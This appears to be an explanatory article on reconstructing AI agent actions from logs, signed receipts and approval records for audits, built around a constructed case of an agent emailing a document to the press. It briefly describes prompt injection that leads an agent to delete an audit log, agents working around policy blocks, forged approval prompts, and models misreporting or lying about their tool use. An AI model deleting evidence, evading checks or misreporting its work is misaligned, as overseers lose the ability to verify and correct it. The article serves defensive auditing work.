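# Reconstructing AI agent actions in an audit when sensitive fields are withheld

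## What an audit of an agent's action has to establish

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, paying an invoice or changing a row in a database. The software around the model, called the harness, runs it, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. An audit of an agent's action tries to establish, from logs and other records, what the agent did, under whose authority and with what result. The auditor can seldom read everything, because the records also contain personal data, trade secrets and passwords, and whoever keeps them often has good reason, or a legal duty, to withhold some fields.

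*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) gives a small teaching example with constructed records. A firm uses an agent to summarise and email the documents in a folder. On 6 March 2026, the agent emails a document to a press address outside the firm after a confirmation in its chat window from the account of a user called Alvarez. The firm's mail gateway, the server that every outgoing email must pass through, logs the delivery. The log of the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions (grants) for particular actions, contains no grant for this email. In an earlier version of the example, in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026), the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone at the firm then has to find out what happened, whether the firm's rules allowed it and who or what was responsible.

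The gateway's log shows much of what happened. Whether the email was allowed depends on whether the firm's rule defines approval as a click in a chat window or a grant from the server. Responsibility is harder still to establish, because several people and organisations were involved in the email and none of them saw all of it.

### The parties and what each can see

| Party | Part in the email case | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
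|---|---|---|---|
| User | Alvarez, who gave the agent its task | The chat, the confirmation box, the agent's own summary of its work | The exact tool call, unless the interface displays it |
| Operator | The firm, which deploys the agent and answers for it | The harness log, and the grant and gateway logs if it runs those servers | What Alvarez understood when confirming; what the recipient did next |
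| Model provider | The company that supplies the language model | If it hosts the model: the text going in and coming out, including the proposed tool call | Whether the harness carried out the call |
| Receiving service | The mail gateway, or any other service the agent calls | The request as it arrived: account, recipient, attachment, time | The user's instruction and the steps before the request |
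| Auditor | An internal or outside examiner | What the other parties hand over | Withheld fields, and events that nobody recorded |
| Affected person | The client whose document left the firm | The consequence, sometimes | Nearly everything else, often including which action to ask about |

These parties also need different things. According to Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, an auditor needs the origin of each record, the policy version in force, the permissions and the decisions that the operator kept. An affected person may need only the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. A single log rarely serves both, since the full version exposes too much and a summary may omit the disputed detail. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want a separate view for each kind of reader, all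 tied to one identifier for the action and one source record.

Published work on agents describes how operators can monitor an agent far more often than how people can contest its actions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents and found monitoring traces clearly described in 37, but a way to contest an action in only one. They chose the sample for its technical detail and counted only what was public, so companies may have complaint routes that the count missed.

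Another problem is that the operator usually keeps the main log of the conduct it must answer for. *Notarized Agents* (2026) makes this its central objection to current practice, because an operator with something to hide can rewrite the log before anyone else reads it. It proposes treating every service the agent contacts as a witness that signs its own record of the contact. In the email case, the gateway could be such a witness, provided that the team running the agent cannot alter the gateway's log.

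### One effect and its causes

Nian and colleagues take the policy-relevant action as the unit of an audit: a tool call, a request to an outside service, a file operation, a database query, an approval or a handover to another agent. An auditor could in principle ask for much more, down to the numerical state of the model at each word it produced. When an audit begins with a complaint, it is convenient to narrow the unit further to a single effect, meaning a change outside the agent that matters to someone, and work back through whatever led to it.

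There are good reasons to leave the model's internals out of an audit. Rules about agents mostly concern actions and permissions. If the rule is that a person must approve every document leaving the firm, inspecting the model's internal numbers won't show whether that approval existed. The model is also only one of the causes of an action. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the harness determines which tools the model can call, with which credentials and within what limits, and that the same model behind a stricter harness might not have been able to email the press. More detail about the internals wouldn't reveal human intent either. Zhao and colleagues accept that even a complete set of records can't establish what Alvarez meant by the confirmation.

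An auditor working back from an effect has to trace refusals and retries, along with the task, the files the agent read, the approval and the grant. Suppose, as Nian and colleagues do, that the agent tried to send an email, a policy check blocked it, and the agent then changed the text and got a person's approval on the second attempt. A log with just the customer query and the final email would show no sign of the block. The auditor needs the blocked attempt to tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around a rule.

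### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

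In the email case, an investigator audits the agent's action by comparing the gateway's log with the grant log. The system is auditable because two servers kept the usable records this comparison needs. If the gateway had kept nothing, diligence would not have helped the investigator, which is why the paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. The paper also calls for engineers to build auditability in beforehand, because nobody can later collect a field that the system never recorded.

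Shi and DiFranzo use an older and more demanding idea of accountability from political science, in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction. A log can be evidence in that process but cannot replace it. A firm might keep perfect records and let an auditor establish a violation, then do nothing for the client whose document it leaked. The system would be accountable under Nian and colleagues' definition but not under Shi and DiFranzo's. Nian and colleagues' narrower definition is enough for reconstructing an action, but the client's remedy has to be settled by other means.

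### The duty to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that they can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives three purposes for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

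*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an EU amendment of 8 July 2026, applies the duty from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their link to products under the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before its date generally comes under the duty only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

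This may require very little of the firm with the email agent, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, not on whether it is an agent. Where the duty does apply, Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems it states what the records are for but not which fields they must contain, and Zhao and colleagues object that it does not say which records would settle a given claim. A system could comply and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether anyone had approved a particular email.

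The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a non-binding statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its companion report on agents includes an auditability principle that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after execution. Under this principle, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the model's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. The list of actions in *Auditable Agents* does not include written reasoning. This reasoning might show that the agent followed an instruction planted in a document it had read, which a list of tool calls might not reveal. It is also likely to repeat any confidential material the agent was reading. The principle does not specify who the authorised parties are.

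### Four ways to make a record checkable

An auditor who receives a log needs some assurance that nobody has altered it. Nearly all the schemes for agent logs use the same few cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the agent's log and the gateway's log hold the same hash for an attachment, the auditor can therefore establish that both refer to the same file without opening it. A hash hides the contents of a long document well, but it gives little protection to a guessable value such as an email address, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

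A *digital signature* ties a piece of data to the holder of a secret key. Suppose the gateway signs the line "file 41ab delivered to the press address". Anyone with the gateway's public key can check that the signature matches that exact line, and the check fails if someone later changes "press" to "client". A valid signature shows who signed the line and that it has not changed since, but the line could still have been false when it was signed.

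A *hash chain* protects the order of a log as well as its contents, because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

- Entry 1: "read folder". Its hash is A.
- Entry 2: "sent email", plus A. Its hash is B.
- Entry 3: "closed task", plus B. Its hash is C.

If someone changes entry 1 to "read nothing", its hash is no longer A, so it doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 2. A person who controls the whole log can still recompute every later hash, so the chain protects best when an outsider already holds a copy of C.

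A *Merkle tree* lets an auditor check that an entry belongs to a log without receiving the other entries. In a log of four entries, the keeper hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a and b together to get e, c and d together to get f, and e and f together to get a single value, the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the keeper gives the auditor that entry with d and e. The auditor computes c from the entry, f from c and d, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with a root obtained earlier. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

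Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Even signing protects only the entries that were recorded. If an email is never logged, the hashes and signatures will all still be valid.

### Detail against exposure

The same tools make disclosure mistakes hard to undo. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), whose authors build a commercial system for governing agents, illustrates the problem with an email. A policy engine needs information about the recipient to decide whether the agent may write to someone outside the company. Auditing that decision months later requires a durable record of it. The simplest way to meet both needs is to copy the address, subject line and body into a log that companies keep for years and from which nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain.

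The obvious ways to withhold sensitive fields all have drawbacks. If the system redacts fields before writing the log, the log is evidence only of an edited version of events, and the auditor cannot tell what was removed. If it hashes every field, no rule can match on any of them. If it encrypts them, whoever holds the key can recover the contents, and the keyholder is often the party under audit.

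*Soei* (2026), a proposal for a filtered log of coding agents, examined 45 sessions from five months of one developer's work. In 16 of them, the raw logs contained text resembling passwords or access tokens, 1,326 records in all. Only 44 of those records were prompts typed by a human. The rest were the agent's own messages and the arguments of its tool calls, so the agent had been copying secrets into new records. The total includes loose pattern matches; 208 were high-confidence, and these contained only five distinct tokens. Filtering the data before it reached the new log brought the count to zero. One developer's files are weak evidence of a general rate, and a search for credentials does not detect client names or medical details.

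*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may hold the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes the log itself a target for attackers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a medical agent, which must be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. It proposes judging any logging scheme by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing personal information irrelevant to those questions.

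Designing a log to meet that test is hard because the fields that matter change with the question. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* examined a set of rules, none of which referred to an email's subject line or needed its body. On that evidence, a designer could safely leave both out of the log. But in the story by Nian and colleagues, the recipient complained about what the email disclosed. An investigator of that complaint needs the body and the attachment above all, and the firm had to decide what to record before anyone had complained.

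## How logs and receipts record an action

After a firm decides which fields to keep, a program has to record them while the agent works. The program may add them to a *log*, a time-ordered record that one party keeps, or issue a *receipt*, a signed record of one action or decision that others can check independently of the system that issued it. A log helps an auditor see the order of events. With receipts, the firm can hand over the one for the disputed email without the thousands of entries around it.

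### From proposal to result

To send an email, a language model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives it arguments. In this case, the arguments are the press address, the subject, the message and the attachment. The arguments that determine what the call does are its *effect-setting arguments*. If the log records the tool's name but not the recipient and the attachment, an auditor learns little more than that the agent used email.

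In many systems the harness passes the call straight to the tool. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, illustrate the danger with an agent that a user has asked to summarise customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback lead the model to propose a database command that reads the table of users and then deletes a table named "audit_log". If the firm kept its records in that table, the harmful action would also destroy the evidence of it. AEGIS, like several similar designs, places a policy checker between the model and its tools to examine each call before it runs. The email would pass through such a system in five steps:

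| Step | What happens to the email | What goes into the record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model proposes sending a file to the press address | Tool, arguments, time, session, user and agent | Harness or policy checker |
| Policy check | The checker holds the call because the recipient is outside the firm | Decision, matching rule, reason | Policy checker |
| Approval | A person accepts or refuses | Approver, answer, time, and the call that the answer covers | Policy checker or approval service |
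| Execution | The harness sends the request to the mail gateway | The request as it arrived | Mail gateway, in its own log |
| Result | The gateway returns a status such as "accepted" | Returned value or error | Harness or policy checker |

In AEGIS, code inside the agent's software intercepts the tool call in the model's response, sends the tool name and arguments to the checker and suspends the agent. The checker extracts all the text from the arguments, scans it for 22 patterns associated with attacks, applies the firm's policies and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call goes to a human reviewer, who sees the full arguments, and the agent stays suspended for up to five minutes. The system records both blocked and allowed calls, so an auditor could see the blocked first attempt in the story by Nian and colleagues.

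Approvals are easy to record badly. In *PCM*, a protocol for messages between agents, Ghosh (2026) notes that agents name their own calls, so a person may have approved a call named "refund-81-approved" that only read a file. PCM keeps the policy decision, the approval request and the person's answer as separate records, and a program has to link them and check what the answer covers before it accepts the approval. Even correctly linked records don't establish what the person saw. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or displayed one action while the agent carried out another. If the firm records only that Alvarez clicked "confirm", an auditor cannot tell whether the confirmation box showed the press address.

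The position of the recording program limits which fields it can fill. Errico compares four positions:

- A gateway on the network between the agent and its tools sees each call with its arguments. It doesn't see the user's original request unless another program passes it on, and it misses calls that take a different route.
- Code inside the harness can see the request, the conversation and any written reasoning, but a bug or malicious code can bypass it.
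- A monitor in the operating system is the hardest to bypass. It sees network connections and file writes, though, and cannot tell that one of them was an email.
- If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer can record only what the vendor exposes.

### The fields of a receipt

AARM is an open specification, by an independent researcher, for systems that intercept agents' actions. It requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the system refuses, and lists what the receipt must contain:

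| Field group | Required contents | Use in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters, time | Shows which file the agent tried to send, and to whom |
| Context | Session identifier and the context gathered by the time of the decision | Connects the email to the original request and the files the agent had read |
| Identity | The person served, the service account, the agent, and their roles and privileges | Separates Alvarez's authority from that of the account the agent used |
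| Decision | Allow, deny, modify, ask a person or defer; the matching policy; the reason | Lets the auditor compare the decision with the firm's rule |
| Approval, if any | Approver, answer, time | Shows whether the right person agreed before the email left |
| Deferral, if any | Reason, and how and when the system resolved it | Explains a delay between proposal and sending |
| Outcome | Result, and error details after a failure | Separates a failed attempt from a reported success |
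| Signature | A digital signature that anyone with the public key can check offline | Shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has changed it since |

The list has two gaps that would matter in a dispute. It includes the policy that matched but not the policy's version. If the firm rewrote its rule on outside recipients in April, an auditor could not tell from the rule's name what it required on 6 March. AARM also lets a checker modify a call before it runs, for example by removing an attachment, but does not specify whether the receipt should hold the original parameters, the modified ones or both.

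One action can also produce more than one receipt. When a system defers a decision, AARM requires a second receipt for the final decision or the timeout. An auditor who receives only the first receipt knows that the email was on hold, but not whether it went out.

The signer and the auditor must convert the receipt to one agreed form before signing or checking it, because the same data can be written with fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version has a different hash. Ghosh found that programs also interpret some data differently. For example, one common parser reads the number 1e400 as infinity, while another rejects it as an error. PCM has every checker apply the same strict reading, because otherwise two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same record.

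An AARM receipt is informative because it records an action's full parameters and context. For an email, the parameters include its text, and the context may describe customer data that the agent read earlier. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a sparser format, in which a receipt for an access decision needs only its type, the time, the issuer, the tool's name and the decision. From those fields, an auditor could learn that a checker allowed the email tool to run on 6 March, but not who received the email.

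Farley makes other fields optional. A hash of the policy would settle the question about the rule's April revision, if the issuer publishes how it computes the hash. With a hash of the tool's input, the auditor could check whether a file or message obtained elsewhere is the one the agent used. The format allows a preview of the input's first 256 characters beside that hash, which could reveal all of a short email. It also includes a way to hide fields and reveal them one by one.

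Another optional field helps match receipts from different systems. It is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions required and the time. Two checkers that examine the same call will compute the same value, but only if they use exactly the same timestamp. The hash does not include the recipient, so a match does not show that both checkers saw the same address.

Farley's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's status page lists the June version as an individual document with no publication stream, and its appearance on the IETF's site is not an endorsement. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, and their standard notice says to cite them only as "work in progress". An auditor needs to know which version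 an issuer followed, because the June version had no value for a call that was waiting for a person's approval and the August version added one.

### Who signs the record

A signature's value to an auditor depends on who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* surveys existing receipt systems and finds that most put the key on the operator's side. In AgentROA, another Internet-Draft in the survey, a gateway controlled by the operator signs the receipts, although they are sent to an outside log. The program that accompanies Farley's draft signs on behalf of whoever runs the proxy between the agent and its tools.

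#### Harness or policy checker

An operator's key is enough for some purposes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses one to catch a model that misreports its own work, for example by telling a user that Alice sent five emails when the search found three. The harness runs the search and writes a receipt with the number of results, a few facts from the output, such as the sender's name, and hashes of the input and output. The model never has the key, so it cannot create a receipt for a search that did not happen. Another program then compares the model's answer with the receipt.

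Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. A third contained no errors. In the rest, Basu altered a correct answer in one of six ways, such as citing a tool call that never happened or changing a count. The system detected 94.2% of the invented tool calls, 87.6% of the wrong counts and 91.3% of the false claims that a search had found nothing, and checking added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones agents make in real use. Basu also assumed that the receipts had not been falsified, so the results support using receipts to check an agent's summary of its work, but not to detect an operator who falsifies them.

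An outside auditor would have trouble checking Basu's signatures because they use an HMAC, a keyed hash in which one secret key both creates and checks the value. The auditor needs the operator's key to check a receipt, and anyone with that key can also forge receipts. According to the paper's text, changing the number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves that number out. In a system built from the formula, someone could change "3" to "5" in a stored receipt and the signature would still pass. To detect the change, an auditor would have to recount the results in the original output, whose hash the signature does cover.

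AEGIS avoids the shared key by using digital signatures, with a separate key for each agent, and links its records in a hash chain. Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation and found that AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each. The slowest 1% took at least 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the paper shows slightly different values, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds. Both medians are small compared with the one to thirty seconds the paper gives as typical for a model's response.

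The measurement covers extracting the arguments, communicating with the checker, scanning for risks and checking the policy. The listed steps do not include signing or storing the record, and a remote checker would add network delay. Nian and colleagues cite the measurement as evidence that auditable agents are practical, but some of them also built AEGIS, and they call for independent replication. AEGIS cannot record calls that bypass its code, and its records identify the program that made a call more reliably than they identify the chain of agents that delegated the task.

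#### The service that receives the action

*Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log.

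The service writes the time on each receipt, so someone who stole its key could backdate receipts to before the theft. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the public log accepted the receipt.

The arrangement fails if the service and the operator collude, and *Notarized Agents* concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. It would also help less in the email case than it seems to, because the firm runs both the agent and the mail gateway. A signature from the recipient's mail server would be more independent, but that server has no information about the agent or the task.

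#### Records graded by author

PCM accepts results from more than one writer and labels each by where it came from. A result that the agent's own process reports is tier T1. If a separate gateway or executor ran the tool and reported the result, the record is T2. A service called the signer, which the agent cannot control, assigns the label and keeps the log. When one agent tells another that "the tests passed", the receiver gets the supporting records with the message and marks the claim proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by T1 records can never count as proven.

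Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained a deliberate lie. PCM accepted 10 of the lies, and it marked all 72 claims supported only by the agent's word as unproven. Ghosh's simplified models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the same lies. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the result holds only if the signer is honest.

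The grading would also be useful in an ordinary audit. An agent's report that it sent an email is different evidence from a mail gateway's report that it delivered the email, and a log that stores both as "email sent" does not preserve that difference.

| Design | Who signs | How it records the arguments | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errico's AARM | The intercepting system | In full | Whoever controls that system |
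| Basu's tool receipts | The harness | As a hash | The operator, or anyone else with the shared key |
| Yuan and colleagues' AEGIS | The policy checker's audit layer | In full | Whoever controls the checker and its keys |
| Farley's format | Whoever issues the decision | Optional hash | The issuer |
| *Notarized Agents*' Sello | The receiving service | As a hash | The service |
| Ghosh's PCM | A signer outside the agent's control | As hidden values that the sender can reveal | The signer; a dishonest executor could also feed it a false result |

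### What a valid receipt leaves unproven

A receipt with a valid signature can still be false, even when it appears to cite outside support. Farley's format lets an issuer list the evidence behind a decision and name the authority it came from, such as a fund administrator, but the issuer writes that name itself. Farley therefore tells auditors to treat the evidence as independent only if the named authority also signed it, with a key that the auditor obtained elsewhere and has grounds to believe the issuer does not control.

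A receipt for an executed call doesn't show that anyone approved the call beforehand. For that, the auditor needs an approval dated before the call that includes the same values for the arguments that determine its effect, or a hash of them. An approval to "send the summary" does not cover sending a different attachment, even if the approval and the receipt belong to the same session.

The outcome field can also mislead. Errico distinguishes a tool's output, the value it returns, from its effect, the change it makes in the world. A mail tool may return "success" when the gateway queues a message, and the recipient's server may reject the message an hour later. The receipt would be valid and its outcome field accurate, but the document would never have reached the press. Similarly, when an agent controls equipment, a controller's acknowledgement of the command "close valve" does not establish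 that the valve closed. PCM allows for this gap with separate records from observers, such as a network monitor that reports which connections the agent's machine made, although a connection does not prove that an email was delivered.

Even a true record can be out of date. All ten lies that PCM accepted were of this kind. A test suite had passed, someone then changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the email case, a genuine grant may have expired or been withdrawn before the agent used it, so the auditor has to check that it was valid when the agent sent the email. Valid receipts may also leave out other actions.

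### A crash between the effect and the receipt

A system can lose records even when no one is dishonest. In Basu's design, the harness carries out a call, then creates the receipt and stores it. Suppose the harness sends the email request at 10:00:00 and the gateway delivers the email a second later. At 10:00:02 the harness's machine loses power, before the harness has written the receipt. The document has reached the press, but the harness has no record of sending it. After a restart, the agent may see an unfinished task and send the document again.

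Errico suggests that busy systems may need to reduce signing overhead by signing receipts in batches, or after the action, as long as they enforce the decision first. A crash could then lose the receipts for every action since the last batch.

The usual remedy is to write two records. Before the harness sends the request, it stores an *intent record* with the effect-setting arguments and a unique identifier for the action. After the gateway answers, it stores a *completion record* with the same identifier and the result. The surviving records then depend on when the crash happens:

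| Moment of the crash | Surviving harness records | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness stores the intent record | None | The harness had not sent the request |
| After the intent record, before the request leaves | Intent only | The email may or may not have left |
| After delivery, before the completion record | Intent only | The email may or may not have left |
| After the completion record | Both | The gateway returned the recorded result |

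The second and third cases leave identical records, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether the email went out. But the records do show which identifier, recipient and file to look for in the gateway's log. If the only record were a receipt written at the end, the auditor would not know to look.

This works only if, before sending a request, the harness writes the intent record to storage that will survive a crash, and sends nothing if that write fails. The harness should also pass the identifier to the gateway, so that the gateway can log it and refuse a second request with the same identifier. This prevents a restarted agent from sending the email, or paying an invoice, twice. A gateway that logs a delivery only afterwards could also crash between the two steps, so it needs its own pair of records.

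The published formats provide parts of this scheme. PCM's signer records its decision before a call runs and the result afterwards, so a decision to allow with no result may mean that the call was interrupted. This is weaker evidence than an intent record, because the harness may have received permission and never made the call. Farley's format records the decision in one receipt and can describe execution in a later one. AARM requires a follow-up receipt only for deferred actions, so a system could meet its requirements for ordinary calls by writing a single receipt after the action takes effect.

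When the harness restarts, it should query the gateway about every intent record that has no completion record, and store each answer as a new entry with the current time and the gateway as its source. If it wrote an ordinary completion record instead, an auditor would be unable to tell that the harness had written it without observing the result.

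## How an auditor reconstructs one effect from the records

An audit of the email to the press address could start from the client's complaint or from the firm's assurance that "a person approves every external email". The auditor should decide what would count as an answer before opening a log. An auditor who reads the logs first will find a click in a chat window, and the firm will then have a reason to say that a click was all it meant by approval.

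### Fixing the question

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records the auditor needs and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's assurance specifies none of these, so Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

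P-7 allows such an email only under a grant from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf does not count. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The new claim covers less than the old one, because it would still hold if the agent sent unapproved emails without attachments.

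The auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy. When the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every email in scope, and each of those emails complied.
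- The claim is *undecidable* in every other case, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues adapted this approach from professional assurance work, in which a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. They left out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), so one unapproved email among ten thousand contradicts the March claim.

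### Working back from the effect

The auditor starts with the effect and looks for the record closest to it that the agent did not write. For an email, this is the gateway's delivery entry, which lists the account, recipient, attachment hash and time. An auditor who started from the agent's log would find only the emails that the harness had recorded.

The auditor then looks for other records of the same email. If the agent's log and the gateway's log both contain the correlation identifier "tx-23", the auditor can match the entries immediately. Without an identifier, the auditor has to compare recipients, hashes and times, which can fail. For example, if the agent sent the same file to the same address twice in a minute, the auditor can't tell which log entry belongs to which delivery.

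The auditor recovers the arguments that determined the effect, here the recipient and the attachment, from the matched entries. The agent's log records what the agent requested, and the gateway's log records what left the firm. A policy checker may have changed the call in between, so if the two logs differ, the gateway's values describe the effect. If the attachment's hashes match, both entries refer to the same file. Differing hashes are less informative because, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a hash can show that a value changed but cannot explain the change without the content.

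Knowing the recipient and the file, the auditor can search the authorization server's log for a grant that covers both and was valid when the agent sent the email. The auditor also needs the version of the policy in force that day.

The auditor next puts the attempts, refusals and approvals in order. Khatchadourian recommends keeping each retry distinct from the attempt before it, because a later success can hide an earlier failure. The auditor also needs to take care when comparing times from different servers, because their clocks may disagree. For one of the emails in the March case, the authorization server logged an approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery. If the two clocks were five seconds apart, the approval might have come after the delivery. The agent's log can help if its entry for the request includes the grant's identifier, because the server must have issued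 the grant by then.

Before reaching a verdict, the auditor traces the chain of responsibility from the program that acted back to whoever started the task. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can identify B but not A, and cannot tell who chose the add-on.

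Finding the step that went wrong is harder still. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs, on which the best of three initial methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Later methods may do better, but an auditor should be more cautious about a confident account of why a run failed than about an account of which program sent the email.

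### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The letters stand for the action, its context, the policy verdict, the responsible party or chain, and the protection on the supporting record. They argue that a verdict lacking any of the five is incomplete or untrustworthy, and they define metrics for how well a record supports each part:

| Part of the verdict | Main metric | Calculation |
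|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | Action coverage | Relevant actions with at least one recorded field, divided by all relevant actions |
| Action (s) | Record fidelity | For each recorded action, the share of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect that the record contains; then the average of these shares |
| Context (c) | Phase coverage | Phases whose existence and type the record shows, divided by all phases |
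| Policy verdict (ν) | Policy decidability | Policies that the record can decide, divided by all policies |
| Responsibility (r) | Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with a complete chain back to the originator, divided by all relevant actions |
| Integrity (σ) | Integrity strength | One of four grades, from no protection to signed |

A phase is an unbroken run of steps of the same kind, such as approvals or retries. The policies are rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The scheme does not cover rules such as "disclose nothing that could identify the client".

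A small invented log shows how the metrics work. Suppose that the agent performed five relevant actions on 6 March and that an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each:

| Action | Fields needed | Fields in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document | File, account, time, result | All four | 4/4 |
| Tried to send an email, which a policy check blocked | Recipient, attachment, time, result | No entry | Not counted |
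| Received an approval | Approver, answer, time, call approved | Approver, answer, time | 3/4 |
| Sent the email | Recipient, attachment, time, result | Time, result | 2/4 |
| Updated the client's database record | Record, new value, time, result | Time | 1/4 |

Four of the five actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. Record fidelity is the average of the four shares, (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.625. The two metrics reveal different faults. A log that recorded only each action's tool name would have perfect coverage but a fidelity close to zero.

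The average also does not show which fields are missing. If the firm added the three missing fields to the database entry, fidelity would rise to 0.81, but the auditor would still not know who received the email. Adding the recipient and the attachment to the email's entry would raise fidelity only to 0.75, although the complaint depends on these fields.

If each action in the table is a separate phase, phase coverage is also 4/5, since the log omits only the blocked attempt. If the log traces only the approval and the email all the way back to Alvarez, attribution completeness is 2/5. Policy decidability depends on the firm's rules. From this log, an auditor could decide whether the agent was allowed to read that file and whether it updated the database during office hours, but not whether the email went to an approved recipient. The score for those three rules is therefore 2/3.

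These calculations were easy because the example included a full list of the agent's actions. In a real audit nobody has that list, so the auditor must either estimate coverage against another record, such as the gateway's log, or take it from a test in which someone knew every action. Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable when its scores meet thresholds set for each deployment, but they give no empirical guidance on where to set them. They also have not yet carried out an audit of a deployed system with all five parts filled in.

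### One missing field

The missing recipient illustrates a proposition that Nian and colleagues prove. If a policy requires a field that is absent from every recorded step that could have supplied it, the policy is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. This is because deciding the policy takes all the required fields. Here, one gateway entry with the recipient would supply the missing field, which no number of entries for emails without recipients could do.

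The result matters most to the people who choose which fields to log. Zhao and colleagues examined an IETF working group's draft on agent identity. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. With only those fields, an auditor could not tell whether any email complied with a rule about recipients. A field the operator withholds leaves the same gap, but the operator can still fill it.

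In the proposition, a field is "required" only when the answer depends on it. If a policy sets two conditions and the record shows that the agent broke one, the auditor can find a violation without knowing about the other. For instance, if the authorization server issued no grants in March, an outside email with an attachment sent that month broke P-7 whichever address it went to.

### The March emails

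Zhao and colleagues constructed the March case as a teaching example. No agent ran, and the case provides no measurements. It shows how the verdict changes across five states of the evidence, labeled A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lists an approval step and an email tool that can send messages to any address, although the agent's task involved a single outside lawyer. The configuration doesn't show whether the agent sent anything, so the claim about March is undecidable.

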